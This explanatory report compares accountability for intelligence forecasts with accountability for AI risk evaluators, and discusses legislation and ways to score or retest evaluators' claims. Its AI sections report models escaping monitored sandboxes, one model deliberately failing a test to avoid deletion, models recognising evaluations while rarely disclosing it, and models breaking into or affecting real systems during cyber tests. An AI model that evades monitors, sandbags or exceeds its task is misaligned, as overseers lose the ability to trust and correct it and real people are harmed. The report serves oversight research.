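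Some of the forecasts had to be made much more precise. In an invented example, analysts write in a report that they "cannot rule out" a confrontation between two armed groups. The corresponding question asks whether the groups will clash before a fixed date, and counts only fighting that kills at least 100 people in a week, with at least 10 deaths on each side. Stastny and Lehner wrote 71 questions in this precise style and left the other 28 closer to the vague wording of the reports.

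Because the reports gave their forecasts in words, Stastny and Lehner relied on the five readers mentioned earlier to estimate the probabilities they implied. Counting an event that happened as 100% and one that did not as 0%, the market's forecasts were an average of 30 percentage points away from the outcome, and the readers' estimates were 42 points away.

Stastny and Lehner conclude that newer information can explain only part of the market's advantage. Traders had more recent news because the market's questions opened between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. If that explained the whole advantage, it should have grown with the delay, but it shrank from 17 points for the shortest delays to 2 points for delays of more than 50 days. The readers' estimates were also still 39 points off after they adjusted them for later events.

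Mandel's main objection, described earlier, is that the readers' own opinions influenced these estimates. He also found that the market did no better than these five readers working alone. Their initial personal forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.188 for the market. After they read the reports, their personal forecasts improved to 0.150, which was better than the market, although chance could explain the difference. Their estimates of what the reports implied scored much worse, at 0.252.

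Mandel thinks the estimates probably lost accuracy when readers tried to extract a probability from pages of prose, since it would be odd for specialists from several agencies to forecast worse than readers who knew less about the subject. The readers also often disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two of them answered, their estimates differed by 50 points or more. This disagreement makes it hard to say how accurate the reports were, and it suggests that ministers reading the same report could reach very different conclusions about a threat.

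Even if the market was more accurate, something other than the wisdom of crowds might explain it. Mandel points out that traders were volunteers, who probably liked working with numbers, and that they chose their own questions, decided when to forecast and got clear feedback. Analysts who wrote reports had to answer the questions they were given, often by a deadline, and faced much more pressure to account for their judgments. Mandel recommends giving the same questions to the market and to analysts who work in the usual way, and varying one condition at a time.

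The reports did have value beyond their forecasts. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecasts away from what they thought the report implied, and in 32 of those cases their forecasts became more accurate. Stastny and Lehner suggest that these readers learned from the report's explanation of events but rejected its conclusion. An agency that replaced its reports with a market would lose those explanations.

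### Overprediction without much blame

On average, both the reports and the market gave probabilities that were far too high, a point about overwarning that neither side of the dispute emphasises. Only about 18 of the 99 events happened, but the average probability was about 43% for the reports and 35% for the market. These averages treat each forecast as the middle of the 20-point band in which Stastny and Lehner placed it.

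The market overestimated by about 17 points, two-thirds as much as the reports did, even though people there traded points and nobody had to defend a published report. This suggests that fear of blame was not the main cause of the overestimates. It could explain the extra 8 points in the reports, but so could readers' difficulty in turning words into numbers.

The questions may have encouraged overprediction. They were about events that somebody had thought worth mentioning in a report, and people may give such events too much weight because someone has raised them. Mandel suggests that forecasters paid too little attention to how rarely such events occur. Traders could also have brought cautious habits from their regular jobs, so the market results do not rule out that blame in those jobs influenced their forecasts. Some of the events may also not have been threats.

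### Why the forecasts had so little influence

To find out why crowd forecasts never became part of normal reporting, Samotin and colleagues interviewed 25 people who had produced or used American intelligence. They asked how such projects could get past the research stage and sorted the answers under five possible obstacles:

| Obstacle | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics, including a lack of career incentives | 60% |
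| Little interest in numerical probabilities | 56% |
| Too little awareness of the platforms' accuracy | 48% |
| Difficulty of using the platforms | 8% |
| Distrust of methods that people could not follow | 8% |

These percentages are only a rough guide. Samotin and colleagues found the interviewees through their own contacts, and the interviewees already knew about the platforms. The researchers also counted an answer under a heading if any one of them thought it belonged there.

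The simplest bureaucratic problem was that no office wanted to run the market. The National Intelligence Council, which produces assessments for all the agencies, took it over and then handed it back to IARPA. IARPA's leaders decided that running a finished system fell outside their research mandate.

Taking part in the market did little for anyone's career. Samotin and colleagues describe no case in which a good score led to promotion or a bad one to punishment, and many interviewees said that analysts had no professional reason to use the forecasts. One former analyst had assumed that the market was for bored colleagues "who did not have an actual job".

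A few interviewees thought the market might threaten careers. One speculated that middle managers would worry about a system that recorded their mistakes, and another said analysts feared being criticized in hindsight. These were guesses about other people's motives, so they do not show that fear of blame ended the market. But if they are right, a scoring scheme may meet the most resistance in the offices where defensive overwarning is worst, because people there already expect any record of errors to be used against them.

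Policymakers' lack of interest may have been the more basic problem. One interviewee argued that major decisions rarely depend on whether a probability is 20% or 40%. That is often true, as in the worked example at the start, where the government should act on either number because both are above its threshold of about 5%. But it should ignore a threat at 2% and act on one at 8%. A forecasting platform would be more useful to policymakers if its questions concerned probabilities close to their thresholds for acting.

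Many interviewees thought a senior official could solve both problems by demanding the forecasts, which would give analysts a reason to provide them. Sixty percent also favoured requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts in their reports and explain any disagreement. Others feared this would become a box-ticking exercise, as ratings of analytic method sometimes have.

Ciocca and colleagues recount similar explanations from *Keeping Score*, a 2021 report from the same research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Some programmes had advanced the science of forecasting but had no clear intended user. Better forecasts are also harder to show off than a stealth aircraft, so officials far from the work may not notice the benefit.

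### Scoring the reports themselves

Agencies could avoid having to promote a separate platform by scoring the reports that analysts already write. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*, propose that analysts enter their main judgments in a database whenever they submit a report. Someone would later record what happened. Published reports could stay the same, and the agency would assign a standard number to each likelihood term. "Likely", for example, might count as 65%, and analysts who meant something different could enter their own figure.

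An intelligence agency should be able to score all its judgments. Smith had thought it hopeless to score the 25,000 or more in nearly two decades of American estimates, but Friedman and Zeckhauser reply that four people could keep up if each checked one judgment a day. Allowing for weekends and holidays, it would take five or six people, which is still a tiny expense for an agency.

Standard numbers, like the official vocabulary, are too coarse for rare threats. The lowest of Friedman and Zeckhauser's seven equal bands covers every probability up to about 14%, so an analyst who exaggerated a 1% risk to 10% would stay in the same band. The agency would need the analysts' own numbers to detect this.

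They argue scoring would improve career incentives. Without it, managers may judge analysts by how many reports they write or how well those reports please superiors. In a 2010 report by the CIA's inspector general, 51% of employees who had left the agency or were considering leaving cited a lack of recognition as a major reason. A record of accuracy could give good analysts, including those who challenge a prevailing view, some of that recognition.

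Friedman and Zeckhauser also think that warning analysts have a reason to exaggerate threats to get policymakers' attention. They argue that scores would discourage exaggeration and show readers how much to discount analysts' warnings. This prediction is plausible, but they have no data from an agency that tied pay or promotion to accuracy. In the same year, Mandel remarked in Policy Options that intelligence organisations hardly ever track outcomes.

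### Successors and survivors

In 2021 the National Intelligence Council announced a new crowd forecasting platform, INFER, which Ciocca and colleagues described as still under development in June 2022. They advised the council to ask people for probabilities directly instead of running another market, since trading is harder to learn. They also wanted the platform to be housed permanently in a central office and the rules for writing intelligence reports to cover its forecasts. These recommendations address the reasons the earlier market had so little influence, but they would not alone change who gets blamed for a missed attack.

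Britain's intelligence agencies have a similar platform called Cosmic Bazaar. Ciocca and colleagues call it a success and cite it as proof that governments can adopt crowd forecasting. Samotin and colleagues suggest that if British officials do use it more than Americans used their market, a comparison could show which design features made the difference. But a popular platform could still have little effect on how readily analysts warn, and neither group presents evidence about that.

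It is hard to tell which of the intelligence platforms are still operating in late 2026. The American market has closed. The research organisation RAND has a public website for its Forecasting Initiative, with questions going back several years. One of them, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How will the Geopolitical Risk (GPR) Index change* (2021), was about how often leading newspapers would use words related to geopolitical tension, and closed in August 2022. An archive of old questions does not show that forecasters are still active or that officials read the results. The 2022 descriptions of INFER and Cosmic Bazaar are also too old to show whether either is still running, since such programmes have often closed or changed hands.

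The Weather Service's scorekeeping has lasted longer. The agency was still comparing tornado warnings with official targets in January 2024, according to Sherburn and colleagues. It has advantages that intelligence agencies lack, including a legal duty to report its performance and hundreds of tornadoes a year to learn from. Its forecasters also rarely have to wonder whether a warning prevented the event, because preparing for a tornado doesn't stop it.

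### What volunteers can reveal about blame

The tournament provides good evidence that training, teamwork and carefully combining forecasts can improve accuracy. All three would probably help an agency whose analysts are honest but badly calibrated, but better forecasting skills might not help if analysts know the right probability and are afraid to report it.

People who volunteer for scoring may also respond to it differently from people who have no choice. Someone who enjoys forecasting might work hard for a better Brier score even if nothing else depends on it. A terrorism analyst who expects an inquiry after a missed attack may reasonably think the same score trivial. If the agency makes the score part of a performance review, the analyst may take it more seriously but also try to manipulate it.

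An agency could learn more by introducing Friedman and Zeckhauser's proposed system in some offices before others. It could choose the first offices at random and record every analyst's probabilities, but include the scores in performance reviews only in those offices. If fear of blame had been inflating estimates and the scores counteracted it, the first offices' probabilities for harmful events should be closer than the other offices' to how often those events occurred. The agency would also have to record when analysts issued warnings, to check whether they were warning at too low a probability.

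## Which claims by AI risk evaluators can be scored, and how accurate have they been?

Overseers who want to reward AI risk evaluators for accuracy first need to know which claims they can check. Some claims are too vague for any event to prove wrong. Others may take years to check, whereas a tornado forecaster usually finds out within the hour whether a warning was right.

### Who the evaluators are

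AI developers test their own systems. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its findings in a "system card" when it releases a model, and in a longer risk report every few months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, studied more than 30 leading systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also run tests, and METR reviews developers' reports.

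METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is typical of AI risk evaluators' work. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report on the models it had by 15 July. One section covered the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research until people lose control of it. METR checked that section using a private version and much unpublished data. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

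SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) gives the threshold as progress at twice the pace before AI helped. Anthropic said its models had not reached it, though with less confidence than before. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that METR later put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. METR and Anthropic can therefore use measurements to argue about the threshold, but they have nothing comparable to measure when they say that a catastrophe is unlikely.

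### What would settle each claim

Evaluators make at least five kinds of claim:

| Claim | What would settle it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a certain task | Another team repeats the test | Days or weeks |
| A capability will appear by a certain date | The date arrives | Months or years |
| A danger "cannot be ruled out" | Nothing, strictly speaking, though later tests may show whether the danger was real | Months, if anyone runs the tests |
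| The risk from a release is low | A catastrophe would count heavily against it, and a quiet period counts slightly in its favour | Perhaps never |
| AI has a certain probability of causing a catastrophe by a certain year | The year arrives, but one result says little about a probability | Decades |

Claims about what a model can do now are the easiest to check. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) makes several. In one test, researchers had models try to break out of a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, while a program monitored their actions. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that in the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 got out unnoticed in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in only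 about 16% of all runs. The 45% figure is the better measure of the model's ability because it excludes refusals, while the 16% figure better indicates what the model will do when asked.

Passing a test shows that a model has an ability, but a model that fails may still have it, because better instructions might bring the ability out or the model might have failed on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that worked out all the right answers and then deliberately failed the test to avoid deletion. An evaluator who says that a model *cannot* do something may therefore be proved wrong months later, even though the model hasn't changed.

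Evaluators also need to say in advance which result would worry them. In a biology trial of Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work. The estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 remained below its second threshold for biological danger. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but wants to know what number would have changed it. Without that number, an overseer who can check the measurement still can't check whether it supports Anthropic's conclusion.

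### Forecasts of AI progress

AI risk forecasts with deadlines can be scored like any other forecasts. The largest record comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran a tournament on catastrophic risks from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

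The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that 38 of the 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. Some were about AI, and others were about subjects such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. The institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38.

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%. These averages may leave out advances that people expected but that never came, and selecting forecasts by their outcome can make even good forecasters look bad, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

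An earlier experiment points the same way and largely avoids this problem. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of how AI systems would score on benchmarks, or standard tests. Forecasters assigned probabilities to a range of possible scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the actual results on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems, were near the top of those ranges or beyond what forecasters thought likely. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most and had not improved by the second year, while machine learning researchers had. Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus were the best calibrated.

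All of these forecasts date from 2021 to 2023, and later forecasters have had several years of rapid progress to learn from. The old errors therefore don't show whether forecasts made in 2025 and 2026 are still too slow. METR says only that it is plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early warning threshold by July 2026. If they had, Anthropic was late to recognise progress that had already happened inside the company.

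### Late on capabilities, or wrong about harm?

In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%. The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but this implies that their extinction figure was too low only if that figure depended on progress being slow.

Suppose a forecaster gives a dangerous capability a 10% chance of arriving and a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. The overall risk is then 0.4%. If the capability arrives, the forecaster should raise that estimate to 4%. The arrival suggests the 10% was too low, but it doesn't show whether the 4% was too low, too high or right. Similarly, someone who predicted every benchmark result correctly could still be far too alarmed about what the models will do.

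Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help show which group's figure was right. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving, and the experts gave it 97%. Nobody could score the forecasts if humanity died out. If it survives, someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely to be right should raise the probability that the superforecasters' figure is right only from 50% to 50.7%.

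An evaluator who exaggerates the probability of catastrophe is unlikely to be found out. In 2026 a senior Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI could kill everyone at more than 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. The researcher may well believe this and may be right, but an evaluator who believed 2% and said 10% to avoid blame would leave the same record.

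### The precaution over Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, called ASL-3. They included better protection against theft of the model and measures to stop it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed these safeguards, but couldn't rule it out because the model did so much better than its predecessor on key tests. Anthropic later described the danger as help for people with basic scientific training who tried to develop such weapons. It pointed out at the time of the release that its rules let it apply a higher standard than it is sure a model needs.

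The phrase "could not rule out" is as hard to refute as "could" in an intelligence estimate. Anthropic did not exaggerate, since it called the safeguards a precaution. But to judge whether it warned too readily, overseers would need to know the probability that Opus 4 was dangerous in this way and the probability above which the company thought the safeguards were justified.

The precaution was a false alarm if Opus 4 would have given would-be weapon makers little real help without the safeguards. The lack of a known attack doesn't establish that, because the safeguards may have prevented one. Researchers could learn more from a trial that randomly assigns people with basic scientific training to use either the unprotected model or only the internet, then compares their plans. If the model made no difference, the alarm was false, though the decision might still have been sensible, because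 a precaution against a 5% danger should prove unnecessary 19 times out of 20.

An accident at Anthropic provides some evidence about what people do without the company's biological filters. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the filters did not run on contractors' conversations with Anthropic's models between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later used one of its models to search the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the models' defences.

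The small number of suspicious conversations suggests that dangerous requests were rare, but it is weak evidence that the filters were unnecessary. The contractors had been hired to help improve the models and may not resemble the public. The search may also have missed some requests, and a single capable person with bad intentions could matter more than all the others. Anthropic thinks such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

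Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offers evidence on the other side. In a reply quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that the company has seen worrying results in trials of its models' help with biological tasks and has blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. But he was writing in October 2026 about Anthropic's models in general, so the attempts may have involved a much stronger model than Opus 4. An attempt also doesn't show that the model could have helped, so it remains unresolved whether the 2025 precaution was warranted.

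### The low rating for Claude Mythos 5.2

In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Claude Mythos 5.2 as low. The concern here is misalignment, meaning that a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The rating is an all-clear, but a qualified one, and it is the latest in a series:

| When | What Anthropic rated | Risk of catastrophe from misalignment |
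|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and other models, including an unreleased one | Low |
| November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Low |

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) began the series as practice for reports that the company's rules might later require.

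If Mythos 5.2's misaligned actions contributed to a catastrophe, the November rating of "low" might still have been a reasonable estimate followed by bad luck. Most people would call it a wrong all-clear, but the rating includes no number that would help settle the question. Overseers can learn more, and sooner, from the narrower claims that support a rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, says that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. If researchers discovered either problem in Mythos 5.2, they would have good grounds to call the all-clear wrong, even if nobody had been harmed.

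Something similar but milder happened with Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) rated its alignment risk "very low" in June. In July, AISI gave the model a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left the internet connection on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic was also finding older incidents in its own records. In August it raised the rating to "low", later explaining that the incidents had made it less certain.

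No catastrophe followed the June rating, so it was not strictly a wrong all-clear, and one upward revision does not prove that it was too optimistic. If an evaluator's 1% is honest and well founded, new evidence should on average leave it at 1%. For example, a one-in-ten chance of bad news that raises the estimate to 5.5% would be balanced by a nine-in-ten chance of good news that lowers it to 0.5%. Over many models, overseers should therefore see frequent small reductions and occasional large increases. If the increases came much more often, the evaluator would be habitually understating the risk. Anthropic's ratings are too few and too coarse for this test, since a fall from 1% to 0.5% would probably not change the word used for the rating.

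### How much does a quiet period prove?

A lack of incidents often reassures evaluators. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

METR did not know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's computer system that January during a cybersecurity test. The company running the test had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but had connected it to the internet by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three such break-ins by Anthropic models. Anthropic found the January case only in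 August, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched a broader selection of about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The incident happened in a test, so METR was right about public use. But the period seemed "quiet" partly because nobody had looked hard enough. METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment missed, and suspected there might be more that nobody had detected.

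A finding of low risk can also be correct but poorly supported. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and badly worded, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on this evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own later tests, and the lack of any report that the model had automated a major field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. A score based only on results would give Anthropic full marks despite the problems with its method.

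Outside agreement can also be less independent evidence than it seems. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they had only Anthropic's own report to work from. They could spot gaps in its argument but had little chance of finding anything the company had overlooked.

### When a model suspects a test

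Good behaviour in a test is even weaker evidence if the model behaves well *because* it thinks it is being tested. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could look harmless during evaluation and then act differently in real use.

An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the high-stakes situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 96% of tests, it will misbehave in only 0.4% of them. An evaluator who ran 100 tests would have a 67% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model classifies only 10% of real high-stakes situations as tests, it will misbehave in 9% of them, more than 20 times the rate in the tests.

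The 96% alone does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves like this. A model might suspect a test just as often in ordinary use, in which case its suspicion would be weak evidence of one. The important measure, as with a warning analyst, is how well the model can tell tests from real tasks (discrimination). The model may also behave the same way whatever it suspects, which is what Anthropic says it wants.

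Anthropic has tried to measure whether its models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scores how far awareness of a test shaped the model's choices. For Mythos 5.2, awareness influenced a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that these figures give almost no information about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the test results for the model's suspicions.

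Evaluators also can't rely on models to disclose when they recognise an evaluation. IAPS cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly recognised evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor recognised them 72% of the time and disclosed this in 11% of interactions.

A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation can also make it look more dangerous. When AISI repeated its July test in a simulation, Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were not real. Some of its attacks might therefore be false alarms, because it might not have attacked people it believed were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour for this reason in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model's arguments that its targets were simulated were invalid. It also often attacked in situations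 where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, and the people in the original incident were real.

Newer models behaved better when researchers examined them after the incident, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Better training may have made the models safer, or they may have become better at noticing tests. The same doubt applies to the low risk rating for Mythos 5.2. The tests are evidence for that rating if the model's good behaviour comes from training, but a dangerous model that recognised the tests could have produced much the same results.

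## Which accountability designs could keep AI risk evaluators calibrated?

An AI risk evaluator can be under pressure to warn too much or too little. An evaluator who approves a model that then causes a disaster can expect an inquiry, much like a terrorism analyst who missed an attack. But many evaluators work for developers or depend on their cooperation, and a developer about to release a model would rather hear that it is safe. A good accountability design has to penalise both missed dangers and false alarms, because punishing only one would encourage the other.

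The same evaluator can err in different directions under the same law, depending on how often the government enforces it. Suppose an independent evaluator loses one contract if it gives a needless warning and 100 if it loses its licence. If the government revokes the licence after every miss, the evaluator does best to warn at any probability above 1/101. If the government revokes it after only one miss in 25, the expected loss from a miss falls to four contracts, and the evaluator does best to warn only above 1/5. A country that wants warnings above 1/21 would get overwarning in the first case and underwarning in the second.

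### What the law would make evaluators answer for

The most detailed proposal in Congress is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. Its strictest rules would apply to developers that, over three years, took in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would have to hire an evaluator licensed by the Department of Commerce. At least every six months, the evaluator would send a signed report to the department and the developer at the same time. An evaluator who concluded that an earlier all-clear no longer held would have seven days to report it, or 72 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

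The FRONTIER Act's licensing rules penalise misses much more than false alarms. The department would have to revoke a licence if models the evaluator had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection against catastrophe. The evaluator could keep the licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An evaluator is therefore safer recommending every plausible safeguard than only those the evidence supports. The Act forbids evaluators to misrepresent facts knowingly, but it does not list needless warnings as a ground for revoking a licence.

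Other provisions weaken the pressure to overwarn. Nobody could sue a licensed evaluator over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury that the evaluator caused by wilful misconduct. The developer also chooses which licensed evaluator to hire, so an evaluator known for false alarms may lose business.

People disagree about whether evaluators should need a licence. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises the power to revoke a licence when an evaluator's work "does not hold up in the field". King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likes the bill's flexibility because it licenses evaluators to judge each developer's safety plans instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

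Anthropic has circulated a rival draft under which evaluators would only have to register. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says developers could pay their evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise it after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Senate negotiators have a third draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

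Neither the licence nor the register would do much for calibration on its own. An evaluator with no licence to lose has less to fear from a miss, so it would probably give more weight to keeping clients. A ban on payment by results stops a developer from offering a bonus for an all-clear, but not from hiring a more lenient evaluator next year. A licence gives the government more leverage, but under the FRONTIER Act the government would use it mainly against misses.

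Existing rules apply more to developers than to evaluators. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and, for each new model, a summary of their risk assessments and of how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require an independent audit. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes an audit requirement as the main feature that set a 2026 Illinois bill apart from the California and New York laws. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to use independent evaluators for their riskiest models, with some exceptions, and to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk. None of these measures holds evaluators accountable for the accuracy of their past estimates.

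### Registering predictions before the tests

Evaluators could build up such a record by writing down their predictions before each test, with a probability, a deadline and exact criteria for each, and giving a copy to someone outside the team. For example, an evaluator might give a 15% chance that a new model will complete a certain cyber-attack in at least half of its attempts. They might also give a 5% chance that, within six months, another team will get the model to do something it failed to do in the evaluator's tests. A proper score would penalise estimates that were too high as well as too low.

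A dated entry also stops people from deciding afterwards that they had expected an awkward result all along. Anthropic could have used one before the biology trial of Mythos 5.2 to state which result would change its decision.

Participants in a 2023 Forecasting Research Institute project made predictions of this kind when they estimated the chance that METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities in AI by 2030, such as the ability to copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. Signatories' estimates under the European code could also go into a register if they included dates and probabilities.

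Unlike most intelligence analysts, evaluators can influence the events they predict. An evaluator who has predicted that a model will fail a test can make failure more likely by putting little effort into bringing out the model's abilities. The people who register predictions should therefore not run the tests. As in intelligence, overseers should also choose some of the questions. Most predictions in the register would concern what a model can do, and a good record on those is only indirect evidence of good judgment about catastrophes. The case for a register is largely extrapolated from intelligence research and forecasting tournaments.

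### Reviewing the evaluator's reasoning

An outside reviewer can assess an evaluator's argument without waiting to see what happens. METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports since 2025, starting with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR receives confidential material, checks whether the evidence supports Anthropic's conclusion, and publishes its criticisms.

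In its May 2026 review, METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it. Besides the faults in the staff survey, Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. METR recommended a larger survey with more detailed answer options, and other evidence that would give earlier signs of progress. It published one review of the version it first received and another that accounted for Anthropic's planned corrections, and it advised readers to use the first. Readers can therefore still see the original errors after Anthropic corrects them.

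A reviewer can object to a poorly supported warning as easily as to a poorly supported all-clear. But such review is process accountability, and in the ten-month forecasting experiment, people held accountable only for their method were less accurate than those held accountable for results. The reviewer may also know only what the developer knows, as when METR approved the rating for Opus 4.6 before anyone had found the January break-in.

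Such reviews are also largely voluntary. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not. METR did review two sections of that report.

METR has also tried making its own assessment instead of checking a developer's. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the pilot. This approach takes more work, but the evaluator can look for dangers that a developer has left out. Using one evaluator for several companies also makes it easier to see whether "low" risk means the same thing at each.

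### Testing all-clears again

A second team has to repeat some of the tests to find an ability that the first team missed, because rereading the first team's argument will not reveal it. The second team should choose the tests at random so that nobody knows in advance which results it will check. Suppose an evaluator says a model lacks 40 specific dangerous abilities and is wrong about four of them. A second team that retests ten of the 40 has a 70% chance of picking at least one of the four. If a retest detects a hidden ability only 60% of the time, the team's chance of catching at least one error falls to 49%.

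Retesting only the all-clears would encourage overwarning, because the second team could find misses but never false alarms, and an evaluator could avoid all embarrassment by warning about everything. The random sample should therefore include warnings too. After a precaution like the one for Claude Opus 4, a second team could run the randomised trial described earlier.

The FRONTIER Act would let the Department of Commerce order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. The bill does not require random selection, so officials might use the power mainly after an incident or a controversial release. They could prevent this by announcing a fixed rate of random checks. METR's own tests of Opus 4.6 were an informal check of this kind.

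Two teams that use the same tools can easily make the same mistake. If a model recognises both sets of tests and behaves well in each, the second all-clear adds very little. The second team should therefore use different methods where it can. It should also work soon after the first, because finding an ability a year later with better tools does not show that the original evaluator was careless. The case for random checks rests on simple sampling arithmetic and on extrapolating from proposals to review quiet cases in intelligence.

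### Leaving the threshold to someone else

Tetlock and Mellers want intelligence analysts to state probabilities and politicians to decide how much risk to accept. In AI, an evaluator might estimate a 0.3% chance that a model will contribute to a catastrophe in its first year, and a regulator would decide whether that was low enough to release the model. The evaluator would not have to raise the estimate out of caution, and overseers could score its accuracy without first agreeing on how much risk is tolerable.

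The FRONTIER Act clearly separates the two jobs only in an emergency, when the Secretary of Commerce decides whether to suspend a model. In routine assessments, evaluators have to judge whether a developer's protection is "acceptable", which the bill defines as enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. An evaluator might have to weigh faster medical research against a small chance of mass death. Two evaluators who agreed about the danger could give opposite verdicts, and no later event would show which was badly calibrated.

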